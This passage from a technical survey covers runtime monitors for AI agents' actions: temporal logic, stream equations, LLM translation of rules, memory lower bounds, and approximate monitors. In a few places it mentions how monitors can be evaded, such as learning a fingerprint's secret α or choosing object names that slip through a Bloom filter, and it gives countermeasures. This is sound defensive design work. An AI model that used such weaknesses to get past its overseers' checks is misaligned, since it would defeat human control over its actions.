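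Thorough simplification stops the growth, because every rewritten formula combines parts of the original with "and", "or" and "not", and only finitely many such combinations differ in meaning. Their number can again be doubly exponential, but the monitor constructs only the ones that the trace reaches. In *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues use a rule-based framework that covers LTL and several other logics. They prove upper bounds on space and time that are exponential in the length of the formula.

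However, rewriting can miss a verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the formula "always (p or eventually false)", which means the same as "always p" because "eventually false" can never come true. When p fails, simple rewriting leaves "eventually false" in the formula after that event and every later one, so the monitor stays inconclusive forever. The automaton method reports the violation immediately, because the emptiness test has already removed the state from which the formula can no longer be satisfied. A rewriting monitor could run an equivalent test after every event, but in general that takes far too much computation. Rewriting is therefore most useful when the full automaton would be too large to build, or when rules change too often to justify building it.

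### Equations between streams

For rules that involve counts and averages, D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *LOLA* (2005), introduced a language called Lola. A Lola specification is a set of equations that define output streams in terms of input streams, where a stream has one value for each event. The notation `s[-1, d]` means the value of s one event earlier, or the default d if there is no earlier event. The deletion rule takes two lines:

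```
ok = approved or (not revoked and ok[-1, false])
trigger delete and not ok
```

The first line repeats the update for "since". Replacing the truth values with numbers gives `count = count[-1, 0] + 1`, and a sum divided by a count gives an average. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest using such measures in place of rules that no prefix can violate. For example, a monitor cannot show that "there are only finitely many retransmissions of each package" is false, but it can compute the average number of retransmissions so far.

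Offsets can also point forwards. Suppose a log entry must follow each deletion within two events:

```
logged = log[1, false] or log[2, false]
trigger delete and not logged
```

If event 11 contains no log entry, the monitor can't compute `logged` for event 10 until event 12 arrives. Until then it stores the unfinished equation.

The memory a monitor needs can be calculated from the offsets before it runs. The analysis uses a graph with a node for each stream and an arrow for each reference, labelled with its offset. A stream's longest delay is the largest sum of offsets along any path from it, ignoring negative arrows. Here `logged` has a delay of two events, and a stream that reads `logged` three events ahead has a delay of five. For references to the past, the monitor keeps as many old values as the furthest one requires. These numbers limit how many values and unfinished equations the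 monitor must store, however long the trace.

The calculation fails if the arrows form a loop with a positive total. D'Angelo and colleagues show this with the rule that every request must receive an answer before the trace ends. One version uses `answered = answer or answered[1, false]`, in which each value may depend on the next, so the monitor accumulates unfinished equations until an answer arrives. Another version gives the same result with one stored bit:

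```
waiting = not answer and (request or waiting[-1, false])
trigger ended and waiting
```

A positive loop may therefore result from how the author wrote the rule, and rewriting can remove it. D'Angelo and colleagues removed all three positive loops from a specification of the PCI bus, a standard connection inside computers, that had 161 output streams. Checking a million simulation steps took 468 seconds on a computer of the time, or about half a millisecond per step. A loop with a total of zero is a different kind of error. In `s = not s`, for example, a value depends on itself at the same event and no solution exists, so the analysis rejects the specification.

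The calculated bound limits the number of values stored, not their size in bits. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that an integer can serve as a stack. When a bracket opens, the monitor doubles the integer and adds 0 or 1 for the type of bracket, and when a bracket closes, it halves the integer. Lola can express the JSON bracket rule this way, and the analysis gives a constant memory bound even though the integer grows by one bit with each level of nesting.

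*Online and Offline Stream Runtime Verification of Synchronous Systems* (2018) describes an algorithm that reads a recorded trace in several passes, each using an amount of memory that does not depend on the trace's length. Lola assumes that all streams deliver their values at the same moments, which suits circuits better than agents whose tool calls take unpredictable amounts of time. Two later languages, RTLola and Striver, allow events at irregular times. RTLola keeps Lola's analysis of the dependency graph. Striver is designed for specifications in which every stream can be computed immediately, so its memory use is also independent of the trace's length.

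### Translating rules with language models

All these methods need a formula or a set of equations, and even experts make mistakes when writing one. D'Angelo and colleagues illustrate Lola with the rule that the number of a's must never be less than the number of b's. The trigger printed in their paper fires when the number of a's minus the number of b's is zero or less, so it would also report a violation when the two numbers are equal.

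The people who know what an agent may do usually write their rules in English, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the rules into formulas. A translation counts as correct if it holds for exactly the same traces as a reference formula. Software can decide this with the emptiness test, which checks whether any trace satisfies one formula but not the other.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas at random and described each in four English versions. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly, GPT-5.5 67%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, up to a maximum of 80 symbols. The deletion rule with "since" has seven, so these figures probably understate how well the models would translate a typical one-line policy.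 Some of the errors also came from the English descriptions, three-quarters of which were written by language models. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

Those tests used placeholders such as "prop1" for the facts. Translating a real rule also requires grounding, which means linking its words to facts that the labeller supplies, for instance deciding which tool calls count as "deleting customer data". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that accuracy drops severely when translators must also do this. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which tests translation in context, the proposed system produced a well-formed formula for 93.7% of the inputs but the intended formula for only 27.8%, so a syntax check would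 have let most of the wrong formulas through. The older general-purpose models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the intended formula for at most 15.4% of the inputs.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that builds formulas without text generation. A small classifier with 421 million parameters answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether it forbids a place and which one, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. The output is always well-formed, and the translator can run on a robot's own hardware. On one of three benchmarks, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model. The version with a fixed list of questions can express only rules that its designer anticipated, so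 a second version builds nested formulas one level at a time.

### Checking the translation and the monitor

Someone who writes a new rule has no reference formula to compare against, as a benchmark does, so Bayat and colleagues translate the generated formula back into English with fixed templates and ask the user to confirm the result. If a model has translated the deletion rule as "once approved", the user has to notice that the English sentence no longer mentions revocation. The error may be easier to see in a concrete trace, such as approve, revoke, delete, which this formula allows although the user wanted to forbid it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies satisfying and violating traces for each rule for this kind of check. If two translations of the same sentence disagree, the emptiness test can also find a trace on which they differ, and the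 user can decide which verdict is right.

Language models are less reliable as a source of test traces. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024), Cohen and Peled used GPT-4 for every step from an English sentence to a Python monitor. It translated 28 of 30 short sentences correctly into past-time logic. When asked for test traces, it was correct for 78 of 90 that were meant to satisfy a rule and 85 of 90 that were meant to violate one. GPT-4 then tested the finished monitors for 15 rules on traces it had generated. It judged 11 correctly and rejected a correct monitor in the other four cases.

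Cohen and Peled checked the monitors by comparing them with an existing tool on 1,000 random traces of 30 events each. They report accurate monitors for 94.34% of the 15 specifications, but 14 of 15 would be 93.33%, so the figure may be an average over traces. Random traces can miss an error that appears only after a particular long sequence. If the monitors store only a few bits, a program can compare them exactly by running both side by side and exploring every combination of states they can reach. There is also little reason to have a language model write the monitor's code, because the prompts described Havelund and Roşu's algorithm, which an ordinary code generator carries out the same way every time.

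For stronger assurance, researchers prove that a monitor's verdicts match its specification. They can prove the monitoring algorithm correct once for every formula it accepts, or generate a proof along with each monitor. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites work of both kinds. Basin and colleagues formally verified a monitor for a logic with time limits and data values, and Finkbeiner and colleagues produced verified monitors, written in the programming language Rust, for Lola specifications. Such proofs do not check the formula itself or the labeller's facts, so a verified monitor for the mistranslated rule "once approved" would still allow every deletion that follows a revoked approval.

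## How much memory does a property need, and what cannot be decided with bounded state?

A monitor built from an LTL formula uses the same amount of memory however long the trace gets. No fixed-memory monitor exists for the JSON rule. A short counting argument shows why, and also gives the minimum memory that any exact monitor for a rule needs.

### Counting the states

A continuation w *separates* two prefixes u and v if the correct verdict on uw differs from the correct verdict on vw. If a monitor were in the same state after u as after v, it would pass through the same states while reading w and give the same verdict on both. That verdict would be wrong for at least one of them, so a correct monitor must be in different states after u and v.

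In the deletion rule for one object, the continuation "delete" separates the prefix "approve" from the prefix "read". No continuation separates "read" from "search, read", so the monitor can use one state for both. Sorting all prefixes this way gives three groups, one for each of the states waiting, cleared and breached.

*Automata Theory on Sliding Windows* (Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, known as the Myhill–Nerode construction. Two prefixes belong to the same group if no continuation separates them, and the smallest exact monitor has one state for each group. With N groups, it needs log₂ N bits to record its current state. Rules with finitely many groups are called *regular languages*. A rule with infinitely many groups cannot be checked exactly by a *bounded-state monitor*, meaning one whose memory does not grow with the trace. *The space complexity of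 recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (Jain and Nayak, 2014) likewise states that algorithms that read their input once and use constant memory recognise exactly the regular languages.

A monitor can check a regular language with a fixed amount of memory, but non-regular languages need much more. According to a theorem by Karp that Ganardi and colleagues cite, an automaton that decides a non-regular language correctly on all inputs up to length n needs at least (n+3)/2 states, for infinitely many n. Storing that state takes about log n bits, so no non-regular language can be checked with only log log n bits.

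Real outputs have a maximum length. If software cuts every output off after N tokens, there are only finitely many prefixes, so every rule becomes regular. This does not help much if the monitor needs nearly N bits of memory. The practical question is how fast the memory grows with output length.

### One bit for each object

Suppose an agent manages n files and needs a separate approval to delete each one. As with the access codes in the previous section, the monitor needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of approved files, because any two sets differ in at least one file, and deleting that file is allowed under one set but not the other. The monitor therefore needs at least n bits of memory.

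A monitor can come very close to this minimum by keeping one flag per file. For a thousand files, the flags take 125 bytes.

Memory becomes a problem when the files do not come from a fixed list. With 64-bit identifiers, a monitor cannot keep a flag for every possible identifier, so it has to store the identifiers of the approved files. By the counting argument, no exact method can do much better, because distinguishing all possible sets of 1,000 identifiers takes about 55 bits per identifier, compared with 64 for writing each one out. If an agent keeps receiving approvals for new files, the stored identifiers will eventually fill any fixed memory. A Bloom filter needs less memory than an exact method, but it sometimes treats an unapproved file as approved.

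Changing the rule can stop this memory growth. If each approval covers only one deletion, the monitor can drop the identifier once the file is deleted, and its memory depends only on the number of unused approvals. With a limit of 100 unused approvals, the monitor has bounded state. The approval process must also enforce that limit, because the monitor has no room to store a 101st.

### Matching brackets

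For text with only one type of bracket, such as lists inside lists, the monitor needs to store only the number of open brackets. This takes logarithmic memory, which is the best possible by Karp's theorem because the rule is not regular.

With two types of bracket, the monitor also has to store the order of the open brackets. A sequence of n opening brackets, each curly or square, can take 2ⁿ forms, and the closing brackets that correctly complete one form are wrong for all the others. The monitor therefore needs n bits, which is also enough to store the list of open brackets. Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2009), in *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, state this linear bound for deterministic algorithms that read the text once. They also show that adding more types makes little difference, because each type can be encoded as a short sequence of two bracket types.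 XML, where each tag name acts as its own type of bracket, reduces to the two-type case in this way.

A monitor that uses random numbers can manage with much less. Magniez and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps only recent brackets in full and compresses older ones into *fingerprints*:

1. Before reading a text with n brackets, the monitor picks a large prime p and a random number α below p.
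2. It reads the text in blocks of √n brackets and matches brackets within each block in the ordinary way. This leaves some closing brackets that belong to earlier blocks and some opening brackets that are still open.
3. It replaces the block's open brackets with their number and a fingerprint. A square bracket that opens at depth h adds αʰ to the fingerprint, and one that closes at depth h subtracts αʰ, with all arithmetic modulo p. Curly brackets add nothing.
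4. When a later bracket closes one of them, the monitor updates the fingerprint and reduces the number by one. Once the number reaches zero, the fingerprint must be zero too.

For example, `[{[` has the fingerprint α + α³. The correct ending `]}]` subtracts α³ and α, leaving zero. The wrong ending `]]}` subtracts α³ and α², leaving α − α², which is zero only if α is 0 or 1. A wrong pair always contains exactly one square bracket, so its contribution doesn't cancel. In general, the remainder is a polynomial in α of degree at most n, which is zero for at most n of the p possible values of α. If p is at least n², the monitor misses a mismatch with probability at most 1/n, and it never rejects a correct text.

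For a text with a million brackets, the monitor stores at most 1,000 pairs of a fingerprint and a count. Each pair takes about 51 bits, for a total of about 51,000 bits. A plain list of open brackets could take 500,000 bits.

The saving has two drawbacks for live monitoring. A monitor with a full list reports a mismatch at the offending bracket, but one that uses the fingerprint can't detect it until every open bracket in the block has closed. For the outermost brackets of a document, that may not happen until the end. The error bound also assumes that the text does not depend on α. An attacker who learned α could write a mismatch that the monitor would miss.

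Magniez and colleagues proved that no algorithm that reads the text once can use substantially less memory than theirs. They also conjectured that extra passes in the same direction would not help much, which Jain and Nayak proved. The table gives the memory for two types of bracket, up to constant factors and, in the first row, logarithmic factors.

| How the checker reads the text | Without randomness | With randomness |
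|---|---|---|
| once, forwards | n | √n |
| T times, forwards | at least n/T | at least √n/T |
| once forwards, then once backwards | still proportional to n | (log n)² |

The backward pass saves so much memory because it lets the forward pass compress far more. The forward pass merges blocks into larger and larger ones, leaving only about log n fingerprints. Merging prevents it from checking certain pairs of brackets, but the algorithm can check those pairs when it reads the text in reverse. For a million brackets, (log n)² is about 400, compared with 1,000 for √n and a million for n.

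Only an offline check can use this method, because the backward pass starts with the last character. Another method for stored text uses even less memory, only a logarithmic amount. It goes through the document one level of nesting at a time, but Jain and Nayak point out that it may need a number of passes proportional to n.

How much memory randomness saves depends on the rule. *Streaming algorithms for language recognition problems* (Babu, Limaye and colleagues, 2011) shows that a randomised algorithm can check bracket matching with logarithmic memory if every opening bracket comes before the first closing one. The paper also describes a slightly modified bracket language for which even a randomised algorithm needs linear memory. This is because a checker for that language could also determine whether two sets share an element, which is known to require linear communication.

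### Limits on depth

A limit on nesting makes the bracket rule regular. If at most d brackets may be open at once, there are 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 possible lists of open brackets, counting the empty one. Adding a state for "violated" gives the monitor 2ᵈ⁺¹ states, so it can store its current state in d + 1 bits. At a depth of 20, it has about two million states and needs 21 bits.

The limit makes the monitor reject correct documents that are nested more deeply. This may be acceptable, because many programs that read JSON refuse very deep documents anyway. If the monitor's limit is lower than the program's, the monitor will raise false alarms.

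A cap on length also limits depth, but less effectively. A valid document of 4,000 characters can have up to 2,000 brackets open at once, so a monitor that relies only on this cap needs about 2,000 bits.

Babu and colleagues extend the idea to formats with a richer grammar than brackets, as long as a parser can process them from left to right with a fixed amount of lookahead. Their randomised algorithm uses memory proportional to r log n, where n is the length of the text and r is the largest number of grammatical units the parser has predicted but not yet expanded. If a designer limits r, memory grows only logarithmically with n. Without a limit, r may grow in proportion to n.

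### Rules about the last n events

Some rules concern only recent events, for instance that an approval must be among the last n events. Checking such a rule can take more memory than checking the whole history, because the monitor has to keep track of what drops out of the window. *Regular Languages in the Sliding Window Model* (Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues, 2024) proves that every regular language needs memory that is constant, logarithmic or linear in the window length n.

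| Rule about the last n events | What the monitor stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| the newest is an approval | one flag | constant |
| at least one is an approval | how long ago the latest approval came | log n |
| the oldest is an approval | one flag for each of the n events | n |

In the second case, the monitor sets its stored number to 1 when an approval arrives and adds 1 at every other event. Once the number exceeds n, the approval has left the window.

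The third rule depends on only one event but requires the most memory. Suppose two windows differ in their i-th event, which is an approval in one and not in the other. After i − 1 more events, this is the oldest event in each window, and the two verdicts must differ. The monitor therefore needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible windows. Anyone could recover the whole window by sending the monitor harmless events and noting the verdicts.

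The logarithmic class contains rules of the form "some pattern occurred recently", their negations, and combinations of these. "At most five payments in the last thousand events" belongs to it, because the monitor can store how long ago each of the latest six payments was. Counting the payments in the window exactly, with no cap on the count, takes linear memory.

For a fixed window length, all three kinds of monitor have bounded state. The classes describe only how memory grows as the window gets longer, and they leave out constant factors that depend on the rule. Ganardi and colleagues describe a family of rules in the logarithmic class for which this factor grows exponentially with the size of the state machine. One of these rules has a machine with 13 states but needs more than 9,000 bits for a window of a million events. Time is less of a problem than memory, since every regular language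 has a window monitor that does a constant amount of work per event.

Rules that need linear memory still need it when the monitor can use randomness, even if each answer only has to be correct with probability two-thirds. If all answers over the whole run have to be correct with high probability, randomness saves no memory for any rule. A monitor that can stop an agent probably has to meet this stricter standard, because a single wrong verdict may stop the agent needlessly or let a violation through.

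Windows measured in time, such as "the last ten minutes", hold a varying number of events. Even the rule "the newest event in the window is an approval" needs logarithmic memory, because the monitor has to determine whether the window still contains any events. For such windows, constant memory is enough only for rules that are always true or always false.

### Monitors with counters

Most monitors are ordinary programs whose memory can grow, so *A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) does not limit its theory to finite state machines. Its *register monitor* has a finite number of control states and a fixed number of registers, each of which holds an integer of any size. It may perform only a limited number of arithmetic operations per event.

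One of their examples is a server that may grant only as many requests as it has received. The monitor adds 1 to a register for each request, subtracts 1 for each grant, and reports a violation if a grant arrives when the register is zero. A stricter rule requires the average number of pending requests over time to be at most 5. For this, the monitor keeps the current number of pending requests, the running sum of that number, and the elapsed time t, and checks that the sum is at most 5t.

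The simplest registers are counters, which the monitor can only increase by 1, copy, and test for equality. Ferrère and colleagues prove that each additional counter makes new rules checkable. For example, suppose an approval process has four kinds of event, and every review needs its own earlier request, every approval its own earlier review, and every deletion its own earlier approval. A monitor can check this with four counters but not with three. The proof again counts groups of prefixes. Prefixes of up to n events fall into more than n³/6 groups, but only the differences between counters affect later tests, so a monitor with three counters has on the order of n² distinguishable configurations. For large n, it therefore cannot distinguish some prefixes that need different verdicts.

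In the classical theory of computation, two counters are enough for any computation. But a classical machine may take any number of steps between reading two inputs, while a monitor has to keep up with the events. Henzinger and Saraç found that assumptions about the system can reduce the number of registers. For instance, if the agent always uses one approval before it receives the next, a single flag can replace a counter.

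In practice, a few more counters use negligible memory. Four counters that go up to a million take 80 bits in total. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities a monitor has to track separately.

A monitor is much more powerful if it can add its registers together. Adding a register to itself doubles it, so a register can store a sequence of bits as one large number, much as an integer in Lola can serve as a stack. Such a monitor can check, for example, that an agent uses the same access key every time, however long the key is. A monitor with only counters can't do this, because counters take on too few values to distinguish all possible keys.

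Six adders are enough to monitor every safety property that a computer can check. Two store the events waiting to be processed, two represent the working memory of a simulated general-purpose computer, and two hold intermediate results. Although the number of registers is fixed, the memory they use can grow with the trace. After n events, a counter holds a number of about log n bits, but the number in an adder can grow to n bits, as much as a complete recording of the trace.

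The simulated computer eventually reports every violation, but there is no limit on how late the report may be. Ferrère and colleagues call a monitor *real-time* if it reports a violation at the event that completes it. This requirement again limits what a monitor can check. For example, three counters can check in real time that an agent sends batches of at most two different sizes, but two adders cannot. Ferrère and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that more adders always let a real-time monitor check more rules. If the monitor may also subtract registers and test which of two is larger, four registers can replace any number of counters.

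Even with multiplication, a monitor with a fixed set of registers cannot check that no number appears twice, a common requirement for one-time keys in security protocols. There are 2ⁿ numbers with n bits, and any subset of them may already have appeared. While the next number arrives bit by bit, the monitor has time for only n + 1 rounds of operations, which cannot distinguish enough subsets. The registers are large enough to hold the list of earlier numbers, but the monitor can't search it quickly enough. An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address, so it can store the earlier numbers in a tree and follow one branch for each bit that arrives, though it still needs memory for all of them.

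### Rules that quantify over data

The phrase "for every object" in the deletion rule is a quantifier over data, and temporal logics with such quantifiers are called *first-order*. If objects can have any name, there is no limit to the number of possible sets of approved objects, so the memory a monitor needs has no limit either. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives another example, the rule that no value may appear twice, which requires unbounded memory even if every event arrives in order.

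First-order monitors are therefore designed to store as few values as possible. MonPoly, which Kekatos and colleagues used on recorded agent runs, keeps a table for each temporal part of the formula. According to *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), the method goes back to Chomicki's work on databases, which Basin and colleagues extended to rules that look a limited distance into the future. For "not revoked(o) since approved(o)", the table contains all objects for which the formula currently holds. At each event, the monitor applies the one-bit update for "since" to the whole set by removing the objects whose approval someone has just revoked and adding the newly approved ones.

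How much a monitor like this can discard depends on the rule:

- Under "once approved(o)", an approval stays relevant for ever, so the table never shrinks.
- Under "not revoked(o) since approved(o)", each revocation removes an object.
- Under "approved(o) within the last hour", the monitor stores the time of the latest approval and deletes the row after an hour. The table then has a maximum size if there is a limit on the number of approvals per hour.

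Tables can hold only finitely many rows, so the formula must not require an infinite table. For example, no table can list every object that has never been approved, because there are infinitely many. The monitor can still check "Delete(o) and not once approved(o)", because it needs to look up only the objects that the agent is deleting now.

DejaVu, another first-order monitor, gives each new value a number and stores sets of these numbers as *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs that test a number's bits in turn and store identical parts only once. If an agent has approval for files numbered 0 to 1,023, the diagram only needs to test whether the higher bits are all zero. DejaVu can also reuse a number once the value it stood for can no longer affect a verdict. The diagrams save no memory for sets with no pattern, because by the counting argument no encoding can store every possible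 subset of n objects in fewer than n bits.

Two comparisons, both made by developers of competing tools, suggest that discarding data matters for speed as well as memory. In *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020), MonPoly found violations faster than another tool when that tool kept its entire history, but more slowly when that tool discarded data it no longer needed. *Reelay* (2026) compares the monitor of that name with DejaVu, which also uses decision diagrams. On two benchmarks whose rules include time limits, DejaVu timed out. Reelay finished both, but it also slowed as the time limits grew.

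### Rules whose memory does not depend on the trace

*Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), a study of monitors for Android, calls a monitor *trace-length independent* if it needs to track only a fixed number of states from the history. A naive monitor stores the entire history and evaluates the rule from scratch at every event.

Havelund and Roşu's past-time monitors and the automata built from future-time formulas meet this condition for rules without quantifiers or time limits. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) notes this for the automata. The condition still holds if a rule has quantifiers that range over a fixed, finite list of objects, because the rule is shorthand for one simple rule per object.

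Time limits are harder. The Android study allows only intervals that start at the present, as in "approved within the last n seconds", and the sliding-window results explain why this helps. The monitor needs to store only the time of the latest approval for such a rule. For "approved exactly n seconds ago", it has to store every approval from the last n seconds, like the monitor that checks the oldest event in a window. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), an implementation then has to maintain a variable-sized set of time intervals instead of a single value from the previous step.

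Some rules with numbers also qualify, even though a number can take infinitely many values. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) proves that monitoring is possible for rules with *bounded lookback*, such as those that compare two quantities only when they occur in the same event. Finitely many formulas can summarise everything about the past that can still matter for these rules.

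Unrestricted quantifiers create a problem that more memory cannot solve. To give a verdict as early as possible, a monitor has to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule. The emptiness test does this for LTL, but no algorithm can do it in every case for LTL with quantifiers over data, a result that *Monitorability for the Modal Mu-Calculus over Systems with Data* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2025) cites from earlier work. MonPoly avoids the problem by checking only whether the formula holds at each event, so it may report a violation later than the moment it became inevitable.

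Aceto and colleagues studied which part of such a logic monitors can handle when the only operation on data values is testing whether two are equal. For every formula in the fragment they found, a monitor can detect whenever the formula is satisfied, but some rules outside the fragment can also be monitored this way. They also proved that no such fragment can include all of these rules if a program must be able to recognise which formulas belong to it.

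One practical compromise is a state machine with a fixed number of registers that store data values instead of counts. *Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (2012) uses such machines to check Java programs against rules such as one requiring text from a web form to pass through a cleaning function before it reaches a sensitive one. The machine can overwrite its registers and be in several states at once, so a finite description covers any number of pieces of text. The set of active states can still grow while the program runs, and the tool has settings that lower overhead by reducing coverage. No algorithm can determine in general whether two such machines accept the same traces, so no automatic check can always confirm that a rewritten rule means the same thing.

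## What does a monitor gain by accepting approximate answers?

Most of the lower limits on memory above apply to monitors that never make a mistake. A monitor often needs far less memory if it is allowed to misjudge an event occasionally or to report a quantity only to within a margin. How useful it is then depends on how large its errors are and whether they cause missed violations or false alarms.

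### Storing a set in fewer bits

Suppose a monitor for the deletion rule has to store the identifiers of a million approved objects. At 128 bits each, a plain list takes 16 MB. A *Bloom filter* stores the set approximately, as an array of m bits that all start at zero. It uses k hash functions, each mapping an identifier to an effectively random position in the array. When someone approves an object, the monitor sets the bits at the object's k positions to 1. When the agent tries to delete an object, the monitor permits the deletion only if the bits at that object's k positions are all 1.

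An approved object always passes, because the monitor never sets a bit back to zero. An unapproved object passes if earlier approvals happen to have set all of its bits. After n approvals, the probability of this is about

`p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k`

The expression in brackets is the share of bits that are 1. For a given amount of memory, p is smallest when k is about 0.69 m/n, which makes about half of the bits 1. The array then needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per object, however long the identifiers are. An error rate of 1% requires 9.6 bits per object and seven hash functions, so a million objects take 1.2 MB. An error rate of 0.1% requires 14.4 bits per object, or 1.8 MB for a million objects.

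A variant of the counting argument shows that no other method can do much better. If a filter in some state accepts 1% of all possible identifiers, that state can represent only sets of objects within that 1%. A random set of n objects has about a 1 in 100ⁿ chance of falling within it, so the monitor needs about 100ⁿ states to cover every set, which takes 6.6 bits of memory per object.

A Bloom filter therefore needs less memory per object, but its array still has to grow with the number of objects to keep the error rate from rising. The 1.2 MB array has an error rate of about 16% after two million approvals and 43% after three million, and eventually it lets every deletion through. A monitor with a fixed array should count the approvals and report when they reach the number the array was designed for.

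The monitor can't revoke an approval by simply clearing the object's bits, because that could also clear bits that other approved objects share and make the monitor block permitted deletions. A *counting Bloom filter* replaces each bit with a small counter, which goes up with an approval and down with a revocation. With four-bit counters, a million objects take 4.8 MB.

### Errors that permit and errors that block

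The kind of error the monitor makes depends on which objects its filter stores. If it stores the approved objects, it sometimes permits an unapproved deletion but never blocks an approved one. If it stores the objects that the agent must not delete, a chance match blocks a permitted deletion, but no forbidden deletion gets through. Storing the forbidden objects is safer when deletions are irreversible, but someone has to be able to list them. That is impossible under the deletion rule, which forbids deleting any object until someone approves it, including objects that do not exist yet, so the monitor has to store the approved objects.

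An error rate of 1% is less reassuring if an agent can try repeatedly. If it attempts to delete 100 different unapproved objects, there is a 63% chance that at least one deletion goes through. An agent that knows the hash functions and can choose object names could also search for a name that passes. Hash functions with a secret key prevent this search, and stopping the agent after its first blocked attempt prevents repeated tries.

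A slower, exact check can remove the errors. If the filter holds forbidden objects, the monitor can release every deletion that does not match and consult the full list on disk only for the matches, which include about 1% of the permitted deletions. If the filter holds approved objects, the monitor has to run the exact check on every match, including all the legitimate deletions, so the filter saves much less time.

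A filter of forbidden items can also stop a language model from copying its training text word for word. Before the model goes into use, a program enters every run of, say, ten tokens from the protected text into the filter. During generation, the monitor keeps the last nine tokens, adds the proposed next token and looks up the resulting run in the filter. If it finds a match, the model has to choose another token.

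The filter never misses a run it has stored. At an error rate of 1%, it also rejects about five harmless tokens in a 500-token answer, which usually matters little because the model can choose a different word. Storing a billion runs takes 1.2 GB, and the filter does not grow with the output because the set of runs is fixed beforehand. However, the filter detects only exact copies, so it misses a copy that changes one token in every ten.

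### Estimates that improve with each event

For some rules, a number is more informative than a verdict. For example, no monitor can refute "every request is eventually answered", but a monitor can measure the longest wait so far. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) developed a theory of monitors that give a numerical estimate after every event and can improve it as the trace grows.

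Their monitor for the longest wait handles one request at a time and uses two counters, one for the current wait and one for the record. When the current wait reaches the record, the monitor continues counting in the record and resets the other counter. If the waits are 4, 2 and 7 events long, the estimates after the three answers are 4, 4 and 7. The estimate never falls, so it is always a lower bound on the longest wait in the whole trace. Once it exceeds an agreed limit, the system has definitely broken that limit. Monitoring the average wait takes three counters and a division, and the estimate can rise or fall. In the same example, the estimates are 4, 3 and 4.3.

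With fewer counters, the estimates are less accurate but still useful. Suppose a server handles payments and searches, and the monitor should report the longest wait for each.

| Counters | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | keeps a current wait and a record for each kind | both exact |
| 3 | keeps both records and one current wait, with priority for payments | may underestimate the longest search |
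| 2 | keeps one shared record, which goes up only after waits of both kinds support it | may underestimate both |

Knowledge about the system again saves memory. If requests never overlap, one counter for the current wait is enough, so ten kinds of request take 11 counters instead of 20. A monitor with a fixed number of states can also estimate the longest wait, but only up to the largest number its states can represent, which each extra state can raise by one.

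Henzinger and Saraç also prove that for some quantities, adding a counter always allows a more precise estimate, however many counters the monitor already has. Their example extends the approval process from four kinds of event to an endless series of numbered stages, in which no stage may occur more often than the one before it. The monitor estimates when this rule is first broken. An exact answer would require infinitely many counters, because the monitor would have to compare every pair of neighbouring stages.

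However, "more precise" here means only that the new estimate is at least as good on every trace and better on at least one, so the theorem doesn't show how much an extra counter improves the estimate in practice. The definitions also cover only the value that the estimates approach in the long run, not how far off an estimate may be at a particular moment, which someone acting on it needs to know.

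### Giving recent events more weight

*Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives such error limits for *discounted sums*. When a monitor tracks a model's accuracy, one wrong answer means little, but an average over the whole run may hide a recent decline. A discounted sum can include many events while giving the most weight to those near a chosen event t. The value at t counts fully, a value i events earlier is multiplied by rⁱ, and a value i events later by sⁱ, where r and s are at least 0 and less than 1. Dividing the sum by the total of the weights gives a discounted average.

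A sum over past events alone is easy to maintain, because the monitor only has to multiply its stored sum by r at each event and add the new value. Later events matter when judging how the system behaved around or after a certain moment, such as a model update. The monitor then has to wait, and the length of the wait can't be known in advance. If the rule requires the sum to stay within some range, the sum so far may be so close to the edge that the remaining events, however small their weights, could decide whether it ends up inside or outside. Cano and colleagues prove that no fixed delay is enough for every trace, so no monitor with finite memory can give exact verdicts.

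A tolerance ε solves this. If the true sum lies within ε of the edge of the range, the monitor may give either verdict, and everywhere else its verdicts must be right. With values between 0 and 1 and no weight on the past, it is enough to wait for the smallest number of events τ such that

`s^(τ+1) / (1 − s) ≤ 2ε`

The left-hand side is the most that the unseen events can add in total. For s = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a tolerance of half a percentage point in the discounted average, the monitor has to wait for 43 events. A tolerance ten times smaller takes 65 events, only 22 more.

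The delay also determines how much memory the monitor needs, because while it waits to judge event t, it has to start on events t + 1, t + 2 and so on, with a separate running sum for each. These overlapping sums cannot always be compressed, at least by monitors that combine registers linearly. For every k, Cano and colleagues found a rule with a delay of k events that such a monitor cannot check exactly as the tolerance prescribes if it has fewer than k registers. With k − 1 registers, some small change to k input values pushes one of the sums over the limit but leaves every register the same.

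This lower bound assumes that inputs can take any value in an interval. If each input is only a yes or a no, and past events have no weight, the monitor can store the inputs themselves, which takes 43 bits for a delay of 43 events.

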